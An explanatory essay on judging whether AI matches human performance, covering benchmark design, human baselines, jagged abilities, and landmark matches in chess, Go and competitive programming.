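# Judging when AI matches human performance in every domain, and what a last human-held benchmark would mean

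## What it means to say that AI matches people

People have compared artificial intelligence (AI) with humans since the field began. The comparisons have used games, exams, puzzles, forecasting contests and, lately, paid work. Most recent ones involve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and can now also interpret images and operate software.

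Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems with each other or with people. The human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks. Most benchmarks don't have one, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026).

"Superhuman" should mean better than the best people on the stated tasks, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses it for scores above average human accuracy, which a competent professional would often exceed too. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a human-level system, which gets at least as many answers right as people do, from a human-like one, which also errs where people err and is unsure where they are unsure. A program that solves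 equations by a method no person would use can be human-level without being human-like.

### The four parts of a human-level claim

"Human-level" has no fixed meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks, the reference group (the people whose performance counts as "human"), the conditions (time, tools, attempts and cost) and the scoring rule. Without these, two people can look at the same systems and the same scores and disagree about whether AI matches people. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. One panelist said it might never happen, and another said it already had.

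In an invented example, an AI system answers 78 of 100 tax law questions correctly in a single attempt, with two hours and no internet. Even with these conditions fixed, whether the system matches human performance depends on which people it is compared with.

| Reference group | Group's score | The AI's 78 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 34 | 44 points above |
| Professional tax advisers, on average | 78 | Level |
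| Three advisers working as a team | 87 | 9 points below |
| Best individual tested | 95 | 17 points below |

Every row is true, and each could support a different headline. The scores also depend on the test conditions. Given two days instead of two hours, the advisers might well average more than 78, while an AI that finished in four minutes might gain nothing from the extra time.

The right reference group depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer considering automation would compare AI with professionals, while someone asking whether AI can make discoveries that people cannot would compare it with the best individual or team. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is a sensible way to represent ordinary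 educated adults, but it doesn't show how AI compares with a surgeon. In practice, researchers often test whoever is available. Romero and colleagues criticize baselines built on graduate students, collaborators and online crowd workers, and point out that a system can outperform typical people but still do worse than the best.

The conditions under which people are tested matter as much, and are easier to overlook. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI can build other AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. The rules let them use an AI coding assistant, so their scores describe people working with AI and are not a baseline for unaided people. Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system under test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry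 and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, the time they had, and any important differences from the AI's version of the test.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scoring rule can matter. The benchmark has 544 elementary questions, grouped into families of four close variants. On pass@1, the share of tasks a model gets right on a single attempt, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 91.2%. A stricter rule gives credit for a family only if the model answers each of the four variants correctly on all four attempts, sixteen correct answers in all. Under that rule, Astra scores 92.4% and Opus scores 63.0%, which widens the gap between them from 6.6 points to 29.4.

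Individual human raters scored 90.8% on the original question in each family, roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 on single attempts and below GPT-6.2 Astra. A panel of four raters deciding by majority would have scored 100%, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people solved. The researchers did not give the raters the sixteen-attempt version, so the stricter score has no human baseline.

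A scoring rule also depends on its answer key. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, most of them about social situations, morals and humor, and found that people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a task about recognizing supportive remarks, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers deliberately chose subjective material, and agreement would be much higher for arithmetic. Still, a model with a near-perfect score on such a test matches the answer key but often disagrees with people.

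### Saturation, contamination and the harness

Even a claim with all four parts in place can rest on a score that means less than it seems to.

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, classed 29 of 60 language benchmarks as saturated. Saturation can come quickly. OpenAI reported that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on one coding benchmark in eight months. Saturation is not the same as reaching human level. If people average 60% and the leading models range from 65% to 90%, all of those models score above the human average, but the benchmark still separates them.

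Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes models from three companies reproducing reference solutions or the exact wording of problems from memory. Contamination is hard to rule out, and a review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) found no detection method that works consistently. This is a good reason to prefer tests whose questions have stayed private, though it doesn't make every high score suspect.

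A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and turns during a test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case in which one model scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark under one harness and 55.4% under another. They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models, which may be an overstatement. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested the same models under different harnesses and saw pass rates differ by only 0 to 8 points, although the amount of text a model had to process per solved task, which adds to the cost, differed by up to 40 times. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests that the findings differ because changing the harness barely affects the ranking of models on some benchmarks but changes it substantially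 on others. In any case, a score measures a model and its harness together.

### Three meanings of "all domains"

The phrase "AI now matches people in all domains" can stand for three claims of very different strength.

The weakest form of the claim that AI matches people is that it does better on average across domains. Suppose people score 80 in each of ten domains, while an AI scores 95 in nine of them and 40 in the tenth. The AI's average is 89.5, so this claim holds even if the tenth domain is the one a user needs.

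A stronger claim is that AI does at least as well as people in each listed domain. The system with the 40 fails this test. Burnell and colleagues build their framework around a claim of this kind. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and work out what percentage of the human sample a system beats in each. Reaching the 99th percentile in all ten is much harder than scoring above the median person in all ten. Even then, they caution, a practical sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

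A claim that AI matches people in every domain also depends on who lists the domains and how finely they divide them. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on image questions that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of them within three tries, including 82.5% of the questions on shapes and charts and 27.5% of those on counting. Treating "vision" as a single domain hides the weakness in counting. Dividing it further reveals that weakness, but a critic can always propose another division.

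If domains are split all the way down into individual tasks, the strongest claim is that AI does at least as well as the reference group at every task a person can do. If A(t) is the AI's score on task t and H(t) is the reference group's, the claim is that A(t) ≥ H(t) for every t. One counterexample refutes it. A human-held benchmark is one on which the stated reference group still outscores every AI system tested. It is a counterexample for as long as that remains true, provided that the human lead is larger than chance would explain and the comparison was fair.

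No finite test can prove that AI matches people in every domain. Suppose a system trails people on some share p of all tasks, and testers draw n tasks at random. The probability that they draw none of the tasks on which it trails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as p is smaller than about 3/n. So a system with a perfect record on 1,000 random tasks could still trail people on nearly 3 tasks in every 1,000, which could be a large number in total. Real tests provide weaker evidence, because nobody has a list of everything people can do from which to draw at random, and testers choose tasks that are easy to write down and grade.

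If the every-task claim compares AI with the best person at each task, it sets a standard that no person meets. A chess champion is not also the best surgeon and translator. Failing to meet that standard therefore doesn't show that a system is less capable than any particular person.

### Uneven ability and Moravec's paradox

The differences between the three claims matter because AI ability rises unevenly. If it rose evenly, the claims would tend to come true together. Kelly and colleagues point to AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow, in work that has passed formal verification, a line-by-line check by computer. Yet several models fail when the same researchers show them a picture and ask how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence. Nguyen (2026),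 in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts it with human understanding, which generally builds up smoothly from beginner to expert.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a similar pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could reach adult standards on intelligence tests or at checkers comparatively easily, but could hardly be given the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Seeing feels effortless because people inherit so much of the machinery for it, so they underestimate how difficult it is.

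Kelly and colleagues compared the kinds of question that people and models get wrong, and found the order of difficulty nearly reversed. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve. Counting objects was among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. Only the order is comparable, because the people answered a larger set of questions than the models did, and the researchers had picked questions that made at least one model fail. Of the models' wrong answers, 73% came from misperceiving an image, including 23% from miscounting. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a separate test of intuitive judgments about images, perception errors accounted for 53% of failures and faulty reasoning for 5%.

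More thinking time does not solve the problem. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score under the sixteen-attempt rule rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. In one such failure, reported by Su and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, then 78, then 121 when asked how many rings in a picture shared one exact color. The right answer was 106, which would be tedious but not hard for a person to reach.

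These figures don't show how often AI miscounts in daily use, because Su and colleagues removed the questions that models already answered reliably. The same model did well on shapes and charts, so the line between what it can and can't do isn't simply the line between thinking and seeing. But the failures make it unsafe to infer an AI system's basic abilities from its advanced ones, as we do with people. A firm hiring a mathematician doesn't need to check first that the candidate can count mugs, but someone does need to check this for an AI system.

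## Chess, Go and programming: single matches against the best people

A match against a champion settles in advance most of what a claim of human-level performance must specify. The game sets the tasks and the scoring rule, and the champion represents the best individual. People can still argue about the conditions and whether a handful of games can show who is stronger. They argued about both in 1997, when a computer first beat a world chess champion in a match, and similar questions have since come up in Go and programming.

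### Kasparov and Deep Blue, 1996 and 1997

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played two six-game matches against Deep Blue, an IBM machine built only to play chess. Both matches used tournament rules, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at normal tournament speed. Kasparov studied how it played, won three of the other five games, drew two, and took the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½.

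Deep Blue searched through possible sequences of moves and replies, scored the resulting positions with a formula called an evaluation function, and chose the move that led to the best position it could force. The formula added up features such as king safety and the arrangement of the pawns. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the team rebuilt the machine between its 1996 and 1997 matches against Kasparov. They increased the number of chess chips from 216 to 480, and the search speed rose from 50–100 million positions per second to an average of 126 million in the longer searches of the 1997 match. But they considered the search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Some of the additions dealt with weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed in 1996, and Campbell later said that Kasparov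 "wasn't able to use the same tricks he used in 1996" (AI Business, *25 Years Ago Today*, 2022).

Kasparov could not prepare in the same way. IBM's team had years of his published games, while the full 1996 machine had played only six games under tournament conditions, all against him. He knew little about the 1997 version except that it had new chips and that Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), had worked on it full-time. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, partly blame Kasparov himself, because he refused to believe the machine could play much better than commercial chess programs and chose openings he rarely used against people.

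The dispute over the machine's logs began with the second game. Deep Blue took about fifteen minutes, instead of the usual three, to choose a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov with no way to fight back. Kasparov thought that only the world's top players could find such a move, and suggested that a person had chosen it. He asked IBM for printouts of the machine's calculations, but weeks after the match he still did not have all of them. IBM later published the logs online.

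The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat thought the bishop move could be explained. A deeper search had shown that Deep Blue's first choice was worse than it had seemed, so the program kept searching, and it was capable of finding the better move. They called the accusation of cheating unsubstantiated. They acknowledged that IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the match's sponsor, so it paid every official, but they noted that this hadn't bothered him in 1996, when he won. Kasparov conceded that he had accepted the conditions. Nobody has produced evidence that IBM cheated, but IBM cannot easily clear itself, because it sponsored the match, competed in it and kept the only records.

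The games were closer than the headlines suggested. Kasparov won the first. He resigned the second in a position that chess players on the internet soon found he could have drawn. The next three games were draws, and later analysis found wins that he had missed in two of them. He lost the sixth in 19 moves after allowing a well-known knight sacrifice. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had mixed up the order of two moves, but Kasparov has since said that he chose the line on purpose, reasoning that a machine would not give up a knight without a concrete gain. On either account, the deciding game was a poor measure of how well the two sides played chess.

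Had Kasparov played on and drawn the second game, and had the others gone as they did, the match would have ended 3–3.

Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and they did not conclude that the best chess player was now a computer. They pointed out that Deep Blue had met only one top grandmaster, because IBM had paid for the match instead of qualifying through the usual events. They added that someone with a different style, such as the former champion Anatoly Karpov, might have given it more trouble. Kasparov challenged IBM to ten more games over twenty days, with an independent organizer and the logs of ten practice games in advance. The rematch never took place, and IBM retired Deep Blue within months.

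### How little six games prove

Suppose two players are exactly equal, and each wins 30% of their games against the other and draws the remaining 40%. A six-game match between them is tied when both win the same number of games, k, which can be anything from 0 to 3. The probability of a tie is therefore

P(tie) = Σ [6! / (k! · k! · (6 − 2k)!)] × 0.3²ᵏ × 0.4⁶⁻²ᵏ ≈ 0.20.

The other 80% splits evenly between the two players, so a Deep Blue exactly as good as Kasparov would have beaten him in about 40% of matches.

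A short match often fails to show even a clear difference in strength. If the stronger player wins 40% of games, draws 40% and loses 20%, the weaker player wins about 18% of six-game matches and ties another 17%. The stronger player would need a match of more than 40 games to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead.

Six games are more informative about a very large difference in strength. Most experts had predicted that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six in 1997. A player who wins 60% of games, draws 30% and loses 10% would score 4.5 on average, and would lose a six-game match about 2.4% of the time. Kasparov's loss was therefore good evidence against his being far stronger than the machine, but weak evidence that the machine was stronger than him.

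The calculation treats the games as independent, but they may not have been. Kasparov wrote that the second game had left a scar in his memory and kept him from concentrating fully in the games that followed. If it affected the four later games, the match provides less information than six independent games would.

It took another decade of matches to settle the matter. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, by then the world champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz, a program that ran on commercially available computers. Two more matches between leading players and programs ended level by the end of 2003. Programs then won decisively in 2005 and again in 2006, when Kramnik lost the last major match between a leading player and a program.

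The gap between chess engines and people is now so wide that nobody needs a match to detect it. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* compares them on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. The best engines are rated above 3600, and the highest human rating ever is 2882. A player who trails by d points should score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game. For a gap of 718 points, that is 0.016, or between one and two points in a hundred games. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but people would remain far behind under any reasonable correction.

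### AlphaGo, and an amateur who beat a stronger program

After 1997, Go replaced chess as the game in which computers couldn't beat the best people. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory, and capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. Go has far more possible moves than chess, so brute-force search is much less effective. In 1997, many people with less than a year's experience could beat the best programs. Some researchers had claimed that computers would never defeat the top human players, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a history of the match that disproved this.

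Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which combined search with neural networks. These are programs that learn from examples, in this case from human games and games against itself. In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by 4 games to 1. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that this came a decade before many experts had thought it possible. Hassabis runs DeepMind and is not a neutral source, but the win did surprise people.

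Lee won the fourth game, and The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026) describes that victory as one of the two things people remember about the match. But "I think I won one game because luck was on my side," Lee said on a television show quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*.

AlphaGo's match against Lee had only five games. If two players are equal and there are no draws, a given player wins at least four of five games 19% of the time (6 of 32 possible outcomes). The top-rated player in 2016 was Ke Jie, not Lee, and AlphaGo beat Ke 3–0 the following year. Other programs soon provided much stronger evidence. ELF OpenGo, a publicly released program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. An equal opponent would do that about once in a million tries.

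By 2022 the strongest publicly available Go program, KataGo, was better still. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) beat it without building a better Go player.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, so it was learning to beat KataGo in particular. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then disallowed early passes and trained another adversary. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed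 above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Training this second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the best human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games. Yet the adversary played ordinary Go badly. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

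Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, then learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine ranked one level below the top amateur grade, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI*. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on a public Go server. *Human games*, the team's page of game records, notes that the attack also worked in the remaining game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

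The table shows how often one side, chosen in advance, would do at least as well as the actual winner did if both sides were equally strong. The chess figure assumes 40% draws, as above, and the Go figures assume none.

| Result | Chance against an equal opponent |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3½–2½ (1997) | 40% |
| AlphaGo beats Lee 4–1 (2016) | 19% |
| Pelrine beats a KataGo bot 14–1 (reported 2023) | 0.05% |
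| ELF OpenGo beats professionals 20–0 | 0.0001% |

By this measure, an amateur's victory over a superhuman program is a much firmer result than either of the famous victories over champions. It is consistent with the 20–0 result because Go players can't all be ranked in a single order of strength. Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices.

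Beating a champion therefore doesn't make a program unbeatable. A program is better than a champion if it wins more than half of their games when they take turns going first. It is unbeatable only if, under the same conditions, it wins at least half of its games against every possible opponent, including one that plays terribly against everybody else. Champions don't look for strategies like that opponent's. They play the kind of Go that wins against strong people, and a program that learns by playing itself trains on a lot of that kind of play but on almost none of the positions that the adversary creates.

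Access to the program made the difference. The adversary could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as its designers wished, while Lee had five games against AlphaGo and Kasparov went into the 1997 match knowing little about how his opponent played. For another match, Kasparov asked for the logs of ten games in advance, which would have given him a small amount of the same access. Nobody knows whether Lee would have won if he had been able to study AlphaGo as thoroughly. But "superhuman at Go" means something different when opponents may study the program for as long as they like, and reports of these matches rarely state whether they could.

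The weakness also proved stubborn. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine adapted the idea better than the machine did and won six games out of nine against Leela Zero, and other people used it against several more programs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

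- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but further training brought the adversary's win rate back from 0% to 92%. Against a still stronger version from May 2024, a new adversary won 56% of games even when KataGo searched heavily.
- The researchers put a program through nine rounds of attack and defense. It learned to resist every adversary it had already met. A fresh one then beat it in 81% of games, after training with less than 5% of its computing power.
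- They replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a different one, and variants of the ring attack still worked.

People can easily defend the ring once someone has pointed it out. In 2024, Go programs were far better than any person in ordinary play, but an expert who knew the trick could still beat them.

### AtCoder, 2025 and 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, hosts about a dozen of the world's best competitors in Tokyo each year at its World Tour Finals. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that must give exact answers to mathematically difficult problems. In the heuristic division, they spend many hours on one problem that is too hard to solve exactly, such as planning routes or schedules, and the program that finds the best approximation wins.

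In July 2025, OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic final. It ran for ten hours with no human help, under the same rules as the finalists. According to heise's *AI loses in coding duel*, everyone used identical hardware and could resubmit a solution only every five minutes. This presumably refers to the hardware that ran the submitted programs, because a model of this kind needs its own data center. The model led for much of the day, but at the end Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, overtook it. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives his score as 1,812,272,558,909 and the model's as 1,654,675,725,406, a lead of about 9.5%. The model finished second, ahead of all the other human finalists.

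A single contest on a single problem is also a small sample. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports that the four-hour run cost about $1,300. The person who wrote the problem had expected it to be hard for language models and was stunned. But this was the agent's first win after many attempts, and it ranked only 66th among active competitors across all the contests it had entered.

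At the 2026 finals, OpenAI's system easily won the two-day heuristic contest, although the organizers had chosen a problem that they thought would favor people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Dębiak's guess that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The next day the system also won the algorithm division, which OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter a year earlier. It solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives the score as 8,300 points to 4,300 for the best person. The system had no internet access. Two problems held it up for hours, which its developers had not expected, and one developer said that it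 could not have solved most of the set six months earlier.

OpenAI sponsored the event in both years, so the old complaint about IBM applies here too. The complaint is weaker in this case because AtCoder set the problems and a computer scored the answers. A second developer reported a similar result soon afterwards in a contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that attempted the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics during the event, with the contestants' limits on time, internet use and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27.

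Dębiak's victory in 2025 now looks like the last human win over AI in these finals. Nobody could have known this on the day, because it depended on the results in 2026 and after. But both sides suspected that AI would win later finals. Dębiak wrote that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)", and OpenAI congratulated the champion "for holding us off this time", in a statement quoted by The Hans India's *Human Coder Triumphs Over OpenAI in 10-Hour AtCoder Showdown*.

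People had less foresight in the earlier matches. When Kasparov won the first game in 1997, nearly everyone expected him to win the match easily, but he never beat Deep Blue again. Even in hindsight, the label "last" is provisional. Understanding AI writes only that 2026 was "probably" the last time people had a realistic chance. The label also depends on whether anyone keeps holding the contest. Chess players have had few chances to add to their record since the big matches stopped in 2006.

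The date of the last human win at programming also depends on the type of contest. In 2025, after Dębiak's win, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, which no human team did. So people lost their lead on problems with exact answers at least several months before they lost the heuristic final.

### Why one match can mark an era

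Most people date the computer's superiority at chess to May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in New York, although a careful statistician would have waited until 2005 or 2006. Some less famous results help explain why people chose that match. Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in a single game in 1996. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, in 2015. TD-Gammon, a program by an IBM researcher, reached the level of the best backgammon players before 1997. None of these results became a landmark outside the field, and each lacks something the landmarks have.

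Fan Hui was a strong professional but not one of the best in the world, so a skeptic could ask for a better player. After an undisputed champion loses, that objection fails. This is the main practical advantage of testing against a champion rather than the samples of students and crowd workers used as the human baseline in many benchmarks. Relying on one champion is still a shortcut, as the point about Karpov's style showed, because another top player might do better. DeepMind needed the later match against Ke to address this in Go, and AtCoder addresses it by inviting a dozen of the best competitors at once.

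DeepMind also played Fan Hui in private, whereas Kasparov's match in New York was public. Up to 500 people at a time watched in an auditorium, IBM accredited more than 300 journalists, and anyone with an internet connection could follow the moves. Besides drawing attention to the result, a public match leaves a record that strangers can check. Chess players used that record to discover the draw that Kasparov had missed. Companies that report test scores from their own laboratories rarely give outsiders a comparable record.

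Agreeing on the rules beforehand stops the losing side from changing the standard afterwards. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin endowed a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion, and Deep Blue's builders collected it in 1997. The disputes over Deep Blue's match that year concerned matters the rules had left open, such as who could see the logs. In 2026 AtCoder offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" to any finalist who finished first and ahead of the AI. Nobody qualified, and the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards instead.

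Backgammon met some of these conditions, but few people thought of it as a peak of human thought, as many did of chess. *Newsweek* put the 1997 match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand", and other articles compared the possible blow to human pride with those dealt by Galileo and Darwin. A match becomes a landmark partly because it contradicts something the public believed.

This makes it a landmark in opinion more than in technology. A test chosen because it seemed to demand intelligence can lose that reputation when a machine passes it. People who had believed that chess required intelligence could decide, after seeing a machine win, either that the machine was intelligent or that chess did not require intelligence, and most chose the second. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* notes that most commentators, including Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chips, denied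 that it had shown true intelligence. Researchers met that same year to discuss what the match meant for their field, and the titles listed in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) include "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

Finally, a win is remembered as a landmark only if later results don't overshadow it. Deep Blue's win in the first game of 1996 was overshadowed when Kasparov won the match. If he had taken the draw in the second game of 1997 and won a rematch that autumn, the New York match would probably be a detail in chess books, and some year in the following decade would be the famous one, even though computers would still have overtaken people. The famous date is therefore a better guide to when the public noticed the change than to when it happened, which it gives only to within several years.

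Pelrine's victories come closest to a lasting reversal, though whether they count as one depends on the definition. They overturned the belief that Go programs could not lose to people, but they did not restore human superiority at the game as people normally play it.

### Narrow skill, and what happened to human play

Each of these matches tested only one skill. Deep Blue was the most specialized of the systems. Its chips generated moves with an eight-by-eight grid of circuits that matched the squares of a chessboard, so it could not have played even checkers without new hardware.

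Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, an essay from the week of AlphaGo's victory, argues that we should expect such results. A tool made for one purpose has no unnecessary parts, so it will beat a general one wherever the purpose is clear. A hoe, for example, digs up roots better than a hand, even though a hand can do many other things. On this view, people will eventually lose at every well-defined task, one specialized machine at a time, and we can learn little about the rest of human ability from any single loss.

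The argument fits Deep Blue well and AlphaGo fairly well. Hassabis says AlphaGo's techniques later helped with scientific problems. That may be true, but it would show that the techniques carry over to other fields, not that the program does. The 2026 programming result fits the argument less well, because a general tool beat the human specialists. A developer of OpenAI's system described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which the company was about to release for general use, with a small harness that let it use more computing power on each problem. Specialization still helps. On the 2025 olympiad problems, the smaller of Ginsburg's two models went from 130 points to 291 after training on contest problems, and to 468 with a procedure for generating, testing and revising many solutions.

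Even so, a contest problem comes with a precise statement, an automatic score and a deadline of hours or days, whereas much of a programmer's job is working out what the problem is. The AtCoder result is weak evidence of how well AI can do that part, and Understanding AI added that human programmers were not yet obsolete.

Human chess has become more popular since 1997, and the standard of play has risen. According to Stafford, more people play than ever before, with a particular increase among the young, and the human world championship draws larger audiences. He cites a 2020 analysis of 125 years of professional tournaments, which measured how often players chose the move that a modern engine ranks best. That share had long been increasing, and it rose faster among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn with a strong chess program at home. The timing suggests that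 chess programs improved human play, though players of that generation also had other new advantages, such as the internet.

The effects in Go have been more mixed. Professionals train every day with programs such as KataGo, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Some in the game worry that personal style is disappearing. Lee, who had thought of Go as an art, retired in 2019. He said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI* that losing to AI had meant "my entire world was collapsing".

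Stafford concludes from chess that activities people care about will still matter to them even if a machine can do them better, because the value lies in the effort and in the person who makes it. This is persuasive for chess, where spectators come to see a human try to win. It is much less persuasive for software or translation, because a company buying either usually wants the result and has no reason to pay extra for human effort.

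## SimpleBench and FrontierMath: where the human score comes from

Most benchmarks compare AI with a human baseline that researchers collected from a group of people, often years earlier, rather than with a human champion. Headlines repeat the score but rarely mention the group. For SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, the baseline came from nine people. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it came from about forty strong mathematicians, and whether they beat the AI depends on how their answers are combined.

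### How researchers make a human baseline

Researchers first decide whom the score should represent. According to *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022), they may want novices, experts or both, and they should exclude members of their own team. They also have to decide how many people to recruit. If individual scores have a standard deviation of s points, estimating the average to within m points takes roughly (1.96 × s/m)² people. With a standard deviation of 10, a margin of 5 points requires fewer than 20 people, and a margin of 2 points almost 100.

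Because people get tired, they usually answer only a sample of the questions given to models. Cowley and colleagues recommend giving both sides the same questions, or at least equally difficult ones, in an order that varies from person to person. They also suggest removing questions so frustrating that people stop trying, which is fair only if the researchers remove them for the models too. A small pilot then shows whether participants understand the instructions and whether the pay is reasonable.

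Pay affects the score as well as recruitment. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how well people solve ARC, a set of visual puzzles, and describes its average as "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at the rate offered. Paying only for correct answers might have produced a different average. Online studies also need attention checks, questions with obvious answers that help identify people clicking at random.

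Time and tools can matter more than any of this. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about images. The 100 people in the main online study scored 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second.

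Finally, the researchers combine many people's answers into one score and report how uncertain it is. The score can be the average, the best individual result, the result of a majority vote, or the share of questions that at least one person solved. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify using any summary of human scores other than the average, unless they summarize the model's results in the same way. Cowley and colleagues want researchers to report how much people's scores varied, using a measure such as a standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval.

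### What most reports leave out

Readers can rarely check these steps. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 human baselines used to judge general-purpose AI models in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. A later version, *Position* (2025), covers 115 baselines and includes a checklist for designing, running and reporting new ones.

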